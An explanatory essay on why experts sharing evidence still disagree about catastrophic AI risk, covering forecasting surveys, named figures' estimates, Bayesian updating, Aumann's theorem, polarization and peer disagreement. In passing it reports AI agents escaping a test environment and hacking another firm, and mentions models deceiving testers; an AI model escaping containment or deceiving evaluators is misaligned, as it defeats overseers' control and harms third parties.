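# Why disagreement about catastrophic AI risk persists despite shared evidence

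## What do experts disagree about, and by how much?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an event that kills a large share of humanity. Some researchers and company heads think this chance is high enough to justify slowing the technology down, while others think it barely deserves discussion. Many people on both sides have read the same papers and followed the same incidents, yet their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a 2023 project with 22 participants, in which the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median doubter put it at 0.12%.

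Numbers like these are credences, the probabilities people give to claims. Here a credence can only express a judgment, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. People in the field often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the informal name for a credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The organizers of the 2023 project defined "never recovers" as a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or a population under one million, lasting at least a million years.

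Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk, and each study sets its own threshold for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict, usually defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which would now mean more than 800 million people. (The Second World War killed about 3%.) Humanity could recover from such an event, so a person can consistently assign a fairly high probability to catastrophe and a very low one to existential catastrophe.

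Researchers often call people who give AI-caused catastrophe a low probability "skeptics" and those who give it a high probability "the concerned." These labels describe only views on catastrophe, so a skeptic may still worry a great deal about AI and jobs. Researchers also often ask specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments on short-term world events.

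### What a panel of experts forecast in mid-2026

The most detailed recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the public group were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. Because the panel is ongoing, the institute can repeat a question, as it did in Wave 8 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

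The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9 of its panel survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked panelists how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered under different scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's later *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers without assuming any scenario.

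| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's median is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one at the two later dates, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Some apparent disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about how fast AI will progress. A skeptic who expects AI to remain an assistant and a concerned researcher who expects it to overtake everyone might give closer answers if they first agreed on how the technology will develop. But speed can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two groups' estimates in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 160.

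The 5% median in the table also hides how far apart the panelists are, so it shouldn't be read as a consensus. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts makes up about half the variation in the forecasts.

The panelists agree much more about smaller disasters. The institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

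The same experts put the chance of a serious accident or attack by 2050 at 62%, and the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by then at 2%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed mostly about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier, smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before that could happen. This is one way two people can expect the same accident but disagree about whether it makes the worst case more or less likely.

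Wave 9 closed in June, so these forecasts predate two developments. A month later, AI agents run by the company OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another firm, and three months after the wave closed, a series of public warnings came from inside the AI companies. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next wave, which ran from June 16 to July 7. That wave dealt with AI's benefits and produced no new figures for catastrophe.

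### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on whether the question is about mass death or extinction, so two people who give different numbers may have answered different questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated nuclear, biological and AI risks. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, again defined as a tenth of humanity dying within five years, the median superforecaster said about 2% and the median AI expert 12%. For AI-caused extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters' median fell proportionally more, so the ratio between the groups grew from under six to about eight.

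The estimates change again when the question covers every possible cause, not just AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament's experts put human extinction from any source by 2100 at 6% and its superforecasters at 1%. In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert gave 10% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 5% to one caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk estimate. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Panelists differed partly for conceptual reasons. Those with a high share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with a low share counted the other routes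 as substantial dangers in their own right. If someone used an AI model to help design a deadly virus, the two groups might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to attribute the deaths to AI.

Surveys also differ in what they count as "catastrophic." In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 surveyed experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is far above LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but the MIT survey used a much lower bar: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. Most LEAP panelists could accept much of the MIT result without changing their own estimates.

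Even small changes in a question's wording have large effects on experts' answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and gave random subsets of them different versions of some questions. The share who saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version. Forecasts of timing also varied. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These are nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years.

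Polls that use words instead of numbers are even harder to compare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet LEAP's public group gave only a 35% chance to an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The samples differ, but it's hard to believe that Americans think extinction is more likely than a much smaller disaster. People probably use "somewhat likely" to express worry, rather than to estimate a probability as they do when asked for a percentage.

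None of this removes the disagreement, because people in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project were given identical questions with identical thresholds and still disagreed widely. Comparing answers to different questions sometimes makes the gap look too small. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the 25% chance of extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with the LEAP panel's 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. The panel's outcome has to be at least as likely as extinction over the same period.

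### Who holds which position

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies that don't divide cleanly into two sides. Still, the best-known positions of 2026 can be ranked roughly by how likely their holders think an AI catastrophe is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the far end of the range, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Amodei's 25% comes next. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also considers the risk from current systems low, according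 to Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, though many retellings left this out. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, likewise puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

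LEAP's median expert gives a 5% chance by 2100 to a much less extreme outcome, which is well below all of them. Sam Altman's OpenAI is harder to place, but eNCA puts it in a cautious middle because it talks about the dangers while speeding up AI development.

Others reject the worry. Yann LeCun has for years called warnings of existential danger overblown. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led those warnings after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so technical standing does not determine which side a person takes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, calls the idea that AI could wipe out humanity nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks oppose regulation and belong to a group that describes the other camp as a well-financed "cult".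 When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none and worried about losing the AI race.

Another group objects to the question itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI labs to pause their most advanced work for six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that researchers who study AI's effects on society criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding harms that the industry already causes. In September 2026, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly called "Terminator" scenarios a large distraction from real issues. This objection is about attention, so it doesn't depend on a particular probability. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 1% and still think that talking about it crowds out work on problems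 people have now.

A person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine which policies they support or where they work. Hubinger and Nanda both work for companies that build the systems they fear. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* favor slowing or stopping the most advanced development, and a person can want that without having a high P(doom). The same person can also be both optimistic and afraid. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

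### What both sides have read

These people's views remain far apart even though they share so much evidence. Shared evidence here means public material that people on both sides have read or could easily read: research papers, published evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves) and incident reports. It includes the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Nobody has read everything, and people choose what to read closely, but skeptics and those who are concerned do argue over the same documents.

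Panelists in LEAP's Wave 9 used the same fact to support different forecasts of when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had chosen to withhold a model called Mythos from general release. Panelists who expected an early restriction took this decision as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments don't have to step in when companies hold back by themselves.

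However, much of the evidence is private. The companies test models that outsiders cannot use, and they decide which results to publish. In late September OpenAI said that it was holding back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched, so researchers elsewhere could not examine it. Even employees may see only some of the evidence. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters, The Jerusalem Post's source, that the organization was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024. The public instead gets testimony, which shows that some insiders are afraid but doesn't let outsiders check what frightened them. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property.

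Private knowledge probably explains some of the alarm inside the labs, but it doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement well. Yudkowsky reached his view from outside the industry, long before there were any powerful models to keep secret. And in the 2022 tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out, the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction was already about eight times the superforecasters'.

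## Should people who share evidence come to agree?

Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out when two rational people with the same evidence should end up with about the same credence, and the conditions are stricter than they sound. So even if private knowledge explains little of the gap, one side isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

### How the same evidence moves two people

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person changes a credence when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a multiplication:

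odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

A person's prior is their credence before seeing the evidence, and it determines their starting odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two people start at the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, 20% for the concerned person and 0.12% for the skeptic. They then see a test result that both think had a 50% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a credence of about 71%. The skeptic's odds rise from about 1:832 to about 1:83, or about 1.2%.

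Both people accepted the evidence, agreed on what it meant and followed the rule exactly, yet the gap between their probabilities grew from 20 percentage points to 70. The concerned person's odds stayed about 208 times the skeptic's, because both multiplied their odds by 10.

The skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 830 to reach 50%. A result would have that ratio if it had, say, an 83% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. It's hard to think of a single test or incident that comes close. This skeptic still says "about 1%" after an alarming result has raised their estimate tenfold, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that someone is ignoring the evidence.

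More evidence of the same strength does eventually bring the two together:

| Results accepted, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

The gap widens before it narrows, and it closes only if each result is still ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, given the earlier results. Four tests of the same model by the same lab may share a flaw, in which case a skeptic can fairly count them as little more than one. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster, at least in percentage points. A single result with a likelihood ratio of one-tenth would take the concerned person from 20% to 2.4% and the skeptic to 0.012%, leaving them less than three points apart.

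### Why people with the same prior can't agree to disagree

In the example, the whole disagreement comes from the priors. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen quite different information.

Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's credence, to know that the other knows theirs, to know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. This condition is demanding, but two people who trust each other and tell each other their credences face to face normally meet it.

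In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible situations into groups, and the person can't tell apart the situations within a group. Take the smallest set of situations that the two commonly know they are in. It is made up of whole groups from the first person's sorting, and also of whole groups from the second's. If it is common knowledge that the first person's credence in a claim is 20%, it must be 20% in each of her groups in the set, since otherwise there would be doubt somewhere along the chain about what it is. The claim's probability across the whole set is then also 20%. By the same reasoning, if the second person's credence is commonly known to be 0.12%, the claim's probability across the set is 0.12%. People with a common prior can't assign two different probabilities to one claim over the same set, so their credences must match.

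Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely situations, and the claim is true in the first and the fourth. Ann can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Bob can tell only whether it is the fourth, and when it isn't, he gives the claim 1/3. If the first situation is the real one, Ann knows that Bob is at 1/3 and Bob knows that Ann is at 1/2, but they still disagree. This is possible because Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his probability. He can't rule out the third situation, where she wouldn't know whether he was at 1/3 or certain.

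On this account, people reach agreement by treating each other's opinions as clues. Aumann imagines two people who each toss the same unfamiliar coin once and see only their own toss. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and doesn't know how many the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised numbers.

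Skeptics and people concerned about AI risk have been announcing their probability estimates for years without coming to agree. The economist Stephen Morris took public disagreement of this kind as an argument against the assumption of common priors, because apparently rational people disagree this way all the time, and Aumann's theorem implies that people who share a prior cannot. Aumann was more cautious. He noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence. He also saw that exchanging credences is a sensible way to pool information but does not reconcile priors that differed from the start.

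In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that each updates only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman builds examples in which weakening any one of these assumptions lets people with the same prior disagree openly. The second assumption looks especially doubtful in the AI debate, where each side regularly accuses the other of not updating properly. A skeptic and a concerned researcher could share a prior and reason flawlessly, yet still not meet the theorem's conditions because neither is sure that the other reasons flawlessly.

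### What unlimited evidence can do

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different theorem, which requires a great deal of shared evidence but not common priors. It shows that two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of data will come to make the same predictions about the rest of it, if they "agree on what events are possible," as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. This means each must give some probability to whatever the other thinks could happen. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) describes the result as agreement among agents who are rational and "not too opinionated."

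Bayes' rule shows why the condition is needed. Someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly zero has odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. The skeptic's 0.12% is low but not zero, and four strong results would raise it above 90%.

However, the theorem covers only predictions about the data stream, and people may agree on these while disagreeing about what lies behind the data. A skeptic and a concerned researcher could both learn to predict exactly how often next year's models will deceive their testers and still disagree about whether that deception will ever lead to a catastrophe.

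In the usual models of learning, people know how reliable their evidence is. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked what happens if people are very slightly unsure of this. They found that for every such model, there is some tiny amount of doubt that keeps two people's beliefs far apart forever, even with infinite shared data.

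Their main example is easy to apply to a very long series of AI safety tests, each of which comes out alarming or reassuring. The concerned person expects 70% of the tests to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. The skeptic expects 75% and 25%. Both also see a small chance that the tests have nothing to do with danger, in which case any percentage could turn up. Suppose the share of alarming tests settles at 70%. This matches what the concerned person expects if AI is dangerous, so they become nearly certain that it is. It matches neither of the skeptic's expectations, so the skeptic decides that the tests are uninformative and goes back to 0.12%. Had the share settled at 75%, the skeptic would have become nearly certain of danger and the concerned person would have gone back to 20%.

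Each person is confident of learning the truth and equally confident that the other won't. In the original version, with priors of one-third and two-thirds, their beliefs stay at least a third apart however much evidence they see. The suspicion can be arbitrarily faint, and the figures of 70% and 75% can be almost equal, as long as some suspicion and some difference remain.

Real people are more flexible than this, and few would discard a thousand tests over five percentage points. Whether they still come to agree depends on how quickly their confidence falls as results move away from what they expected. Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement can fail when confidence falls slowly, as in distributions with fat tails, but survives when it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. They also find that the two people's beliefs can stay close for long periods before drifting apart. So the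 result shows that agreement is not guaranteed, which is a weaker claim than that people should expect to disagree.

Inspectors who find radioactive traces at three sites in a country will probably suspect a secret weapons program, but if they find traces everywhere they look, they'll begin to suspect their instruments. Similarly, a skeptic who hears that every model on the market has failed a deception test may conclude that the test is measuring something other than deception.

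### When the same fact counts for both sides

Two people who share evidence can also disagree about which hypothesis it supports. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice assumes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob assumes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger, and their likelihood ratios for the hypothesis that Smith is stronger fall on opposite sides of 1.

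Two people's beliefs can move further apart after they see the same evidence, which is called belief polarization. Jern and colleagues show that this can follow from Bayes' rule, even when both people agree on how all the parts of the problem are related and differ only in their priors. Psychologists have often treated it as a failure of reasoning.

One of their cases concerns whether the death penalty deters crime. Alice starts out 80% confident that it does, and Bob 20%. Each believes that most experts probably disagree with them, with Alice giving a 20% chance that expert opinion favors deterrence and Bob giving 80%. Both accept that a study reaches the correct answer 90% of the time when the experts are right, but that the experts' bias reduces this to 50% when they are wrong.

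Alice and Bob now read the same two studies, one finding deterrence and one finding none. This pair of results has a 25% chance if studies are coin flips and a 9% chance if they are accurate, so the split is evidence that the experts are wrong. Each reader thinks the experts are on the other side, so each becomes more confident. For Alice, the pair has a probability of 21.8% if the death penalty deters and 12.2% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favor of deterrence. For Bob, the two figures are reversed. Alice's probability that the death penalty deters rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

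People who agree on how the evidence arises can move in opposite directions only if a further belief, here about the experts, affects what the evidence means. Even then, when Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random, both people became more extreme in only about 5% to 12% of trials. The researchers claim only that moving apart doesn't prove irrationality, not that real readers of death penalty studies reason like Alice and Bob.

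Such further beliefs can affect how people interpret AI incidents. Jern and colleagues discuss an experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about the same safely contained breakdown and each grew more confident in their view. A supporter may think that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe industry contains them, while an opponent may think that a safe industry wouldn't have them. Something similar could happen if an AI system escaped a test and was then stopped. Suppose the skeptic, like some of the LEAP panelists, expects small disasters to bring protective rules and so gives the incident a likelihood ratio of one-half, while the concerned person gives it 10. The concerned person's probability rises to 71%, as before, but the skeptic's falls to 0.06%, and the ratio of their odds grows from 208 to about 4,200.

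This excuse has limits. Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that a person who follows Bayes' rule can't predict which way their own opinion will drift, because their prior must already equal their best estimate of their later credence. In the first example, before the test result comes in, the concerned person sees a 14% chance of an alarming result, which would raise their credence to 71%, and an 86% chance of no such result, which would lower it to about 12%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is exactly their prior of 20%.

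So a skeptic who expects next year's incident reports to calm them should be calmer now. If both camps can foresee that whatever happens will confirm their views, they aren't behaving like Alice and Bob. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions, since different background beliefs aren't enough to make it rational.

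### Should an equal's disagreement change a person's mind?

The fact that an intelligent, informed person disagrees is also evidence, separate from the evidence about AI discussed so far. Philosophers have argued about how much it should count, usually starting from the case of "epistemic peers," people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at reasoning about it.

Conciliationists hold that a person who disagrees with a peer should move substantially toward the peer's view. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Over years of doing this, they have been right equally often when they differed. Christensen thinks the first friend should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. The same goes for two forecasters with equal records and the same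 weather data, one of whom gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. According to Kelly (2010), Adam Elga defends the strongest version of this position, the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own.

The result of giving equal weight to 20% and 0.12% depends on how they are averaged. Averaging the percentages gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds, which Bayes' rule updates by multiplication, gives about 1.7%. To reach 10%, the skeptic must treat the other person's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 93, while the concerned person needs a ratio of only a little over 2 in the opposite direction. To reach 1.7%, each person adjusts their odds by the same factor, about 14.

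Kelly (2006) gave an early defense of the opposing, steadfast position, which holds that who is being reasonable typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. If the evidence really supports 0.12%, a skeptic who has recognized this doesn't have to abandon that estimate because someone else has made a mistake. But this view gives little guidance to the people who disagree, because each thinks they judged correctly, and the one who is wrong will feel just as entitled to stand firm.

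Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that conciliationists have their own problem. Not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does should, by its own standard, become less confident in it.

Permissivists think the same body of evidence can rationally support more than one credence. They reject the uniqueness thesis, which Lederman states roughly as follows: if one person's attitude is fully rational given their total evidence, anyone with the same evidence and a different attitude is less than fully rational. This thesis makes disagreement look alarming because it implies that at least one of the two people in the running example started with a credence that was less than fully rational. If permissivism is true, both starting credences may have been fully rational.

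Christensen objects that this tolerance is hard to act on. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same literature. One thinks theory A is 65% likely and theory B 35%, and the other has the numbers reversed, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. If A is true, the patient's best hope is an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can hardly say that the opposite opinion is just as well supported and then order the treatment because they happen to favor A. A concerned researcher who calls the skeptic's 0.12% equally reasonable but still demands a costly halt to AI development is in much the same position, as is a skeptic who grants that 20% is reasonable but wants to race ahead. Permissivism may be right about what each person can believe, but people who disagree can't use it to decide what to do together.

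### Experts who don't see each other as equals

Most of these arguments assume two people who accept each other as peers, which is often not the case in the AI debate. In the 2023 project, the concerned participants were all AI specialists, while the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. A specialist may think that forecasters who excel at predicting next year's elections have no special skill with unprecedented technology. A superforecaster may think that people choose to study AI catastrophe because they already fear it, and that the specialists have no record of accurate prediction to offset this concern.

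Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, argues that people must judge their opponents' credentials independently of the reasoning in dispute. This rule separates good reasons for discounting an opponent's view from bad ones. A listener at a music contest can discount a man's claim that Aksel played best after learning that the man is Aksel's father. In the restaurant, one friend can't discount the other's answer by arguing that the right answer is $43. The rule permits the complaints about elections and self-selection, if they're true, but it doesn't permit dismissing people as poor judges because they think AI will kill us.

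The rule still lets people keep their views in many cases, because it requires them to give ground only when they have strong independent reasons to respect the other side. Lacking reasons to dismiss the other side is not enough. Christensen thinks philosophers usually do have reasons for respect, even though nobody keeps a record of which philosophers turn out to be right. They can judge one another's training, knowledge of the literature and skill in argument. The sides also change from one issue to the next, so it would be strange if the best philosophers were all on one's own side every time.

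Views on AI may not be so well mixed. Someone who expects catastrophe may also disagree with the skeptic about how fast AI will improve, whether its goals will go wrong and whether anyone could stop it. The skeptic will then think this opponent is wrong about several related questions. If the skeptic sets those questions aside to judge the opponent fairly, there may be little left to judge by. Defenders of equal weight accept that their view doesn't require suspending judgment in such cases, where it provides no clear guidance.

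Suppose the skeptic thinks that specialists would be only twice as likely to be this worried if a catastrophe were coming as they would be if it weren't. Their worry then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and by Bayes' rule it raises the skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.24%. That is a rational response to a group whose judgment one doubts, but it barely reduces the disagreement. The change is small mainly because the skeptic doubts the specialists' judgment, so the skeptic ought to have good independent grounds for that doubt.

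Even people who doubt each other have some reason for humility. Christensen, drawing on the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, argues that if a field persistently fails to reach consensus, its methods aren't a reliable way of finding the truth, and everyone who uses them should lose some confidence. This pushes the two camps in opposite directions. A concerned person who becomes less sure of their arguments will probably lower their estimate of the risk. A skeptic at 0.12% is already 99.88% confident that there will be no catastrophe, so they can only become less confident by raising their estimate.

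The most pessimistic account is that argument between the two sides may be impossible. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) claims that argument works only when people share background beliefs and agree on procedures. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because both trust the record book. A deep disagreement arises when people's basic commitments clash. In the dispute over abortion, for example, the two sides can agree on all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Fogelin finds that each position is backed by a system of beliefs and ways of thinking that support one another. Even if the people involved are unbiased, consistent and rigorous, they have no rational procedure for settling the matter.

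Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two accounts of deep disagreement. In one, framework principles are by their nature beyond rational argument. In the other, the two people lack common ground. The second account suits AI risk better because it allows for degrees, and skeptics and the concerned clearly have some common ground. They answer the same questions in probabilities, accept many of the same facts and, in the LEAP panel, gave similar odds of a smaller AI disaster. But they have no source they both trust for how often technologies like AI have ended in catastrophe, and they disagree about whether to use past inventions or theoretical arguments about advanced AI instead.

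Fogelin didn't think deep disagreements were common, and he warned that a dispute can be heated, or even impossible to settle, without being deep, as when one person is just stubborn. The mark of a deep disagreement is that it persists after both sides have answered each other's ordinary criticisms. Nobody can tell whether the disagreement about AI risk is deep until skeptics and the concerned have spent a long time trying to answer each other.

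## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts worked together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought skeptics and concerned experts together, first in a large tournament in 2022 and then in a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both times, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the risks it covered. Over four months, they completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, much of it in teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers designed these stages to reward accurate predictions and written reasons that made others' predictions more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so on long-run questions the organizers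 scored participants by how well they predicted each other's forecasts.

Participants therefore stood to gain from both persuading and understanding the other side. But at the end, the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

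Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups were often much closer on the near future than on extinction. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in participants' views would be puzzling in ideal Bayesians, but is less so in ordinary people who look for evidence that confirms their views and have little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts only about the long run and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

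The overestimate is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, because people who misjudge what others think may have been listening mostly to those who agree with them. The extreme long-run forecasts also have an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from much more powerful AI has no reason to predict anything dramatic for next year. Even ideal Bayesians with different priors would not necessarily have converged.

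Critics offered simpler explanations for the results. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, a longer conversation between better-prepared people should have closed much of the gap.

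### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on how to investigate their dispute. It recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. It also sought eleven people likely to put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants also had strong records in short-term forecasting.

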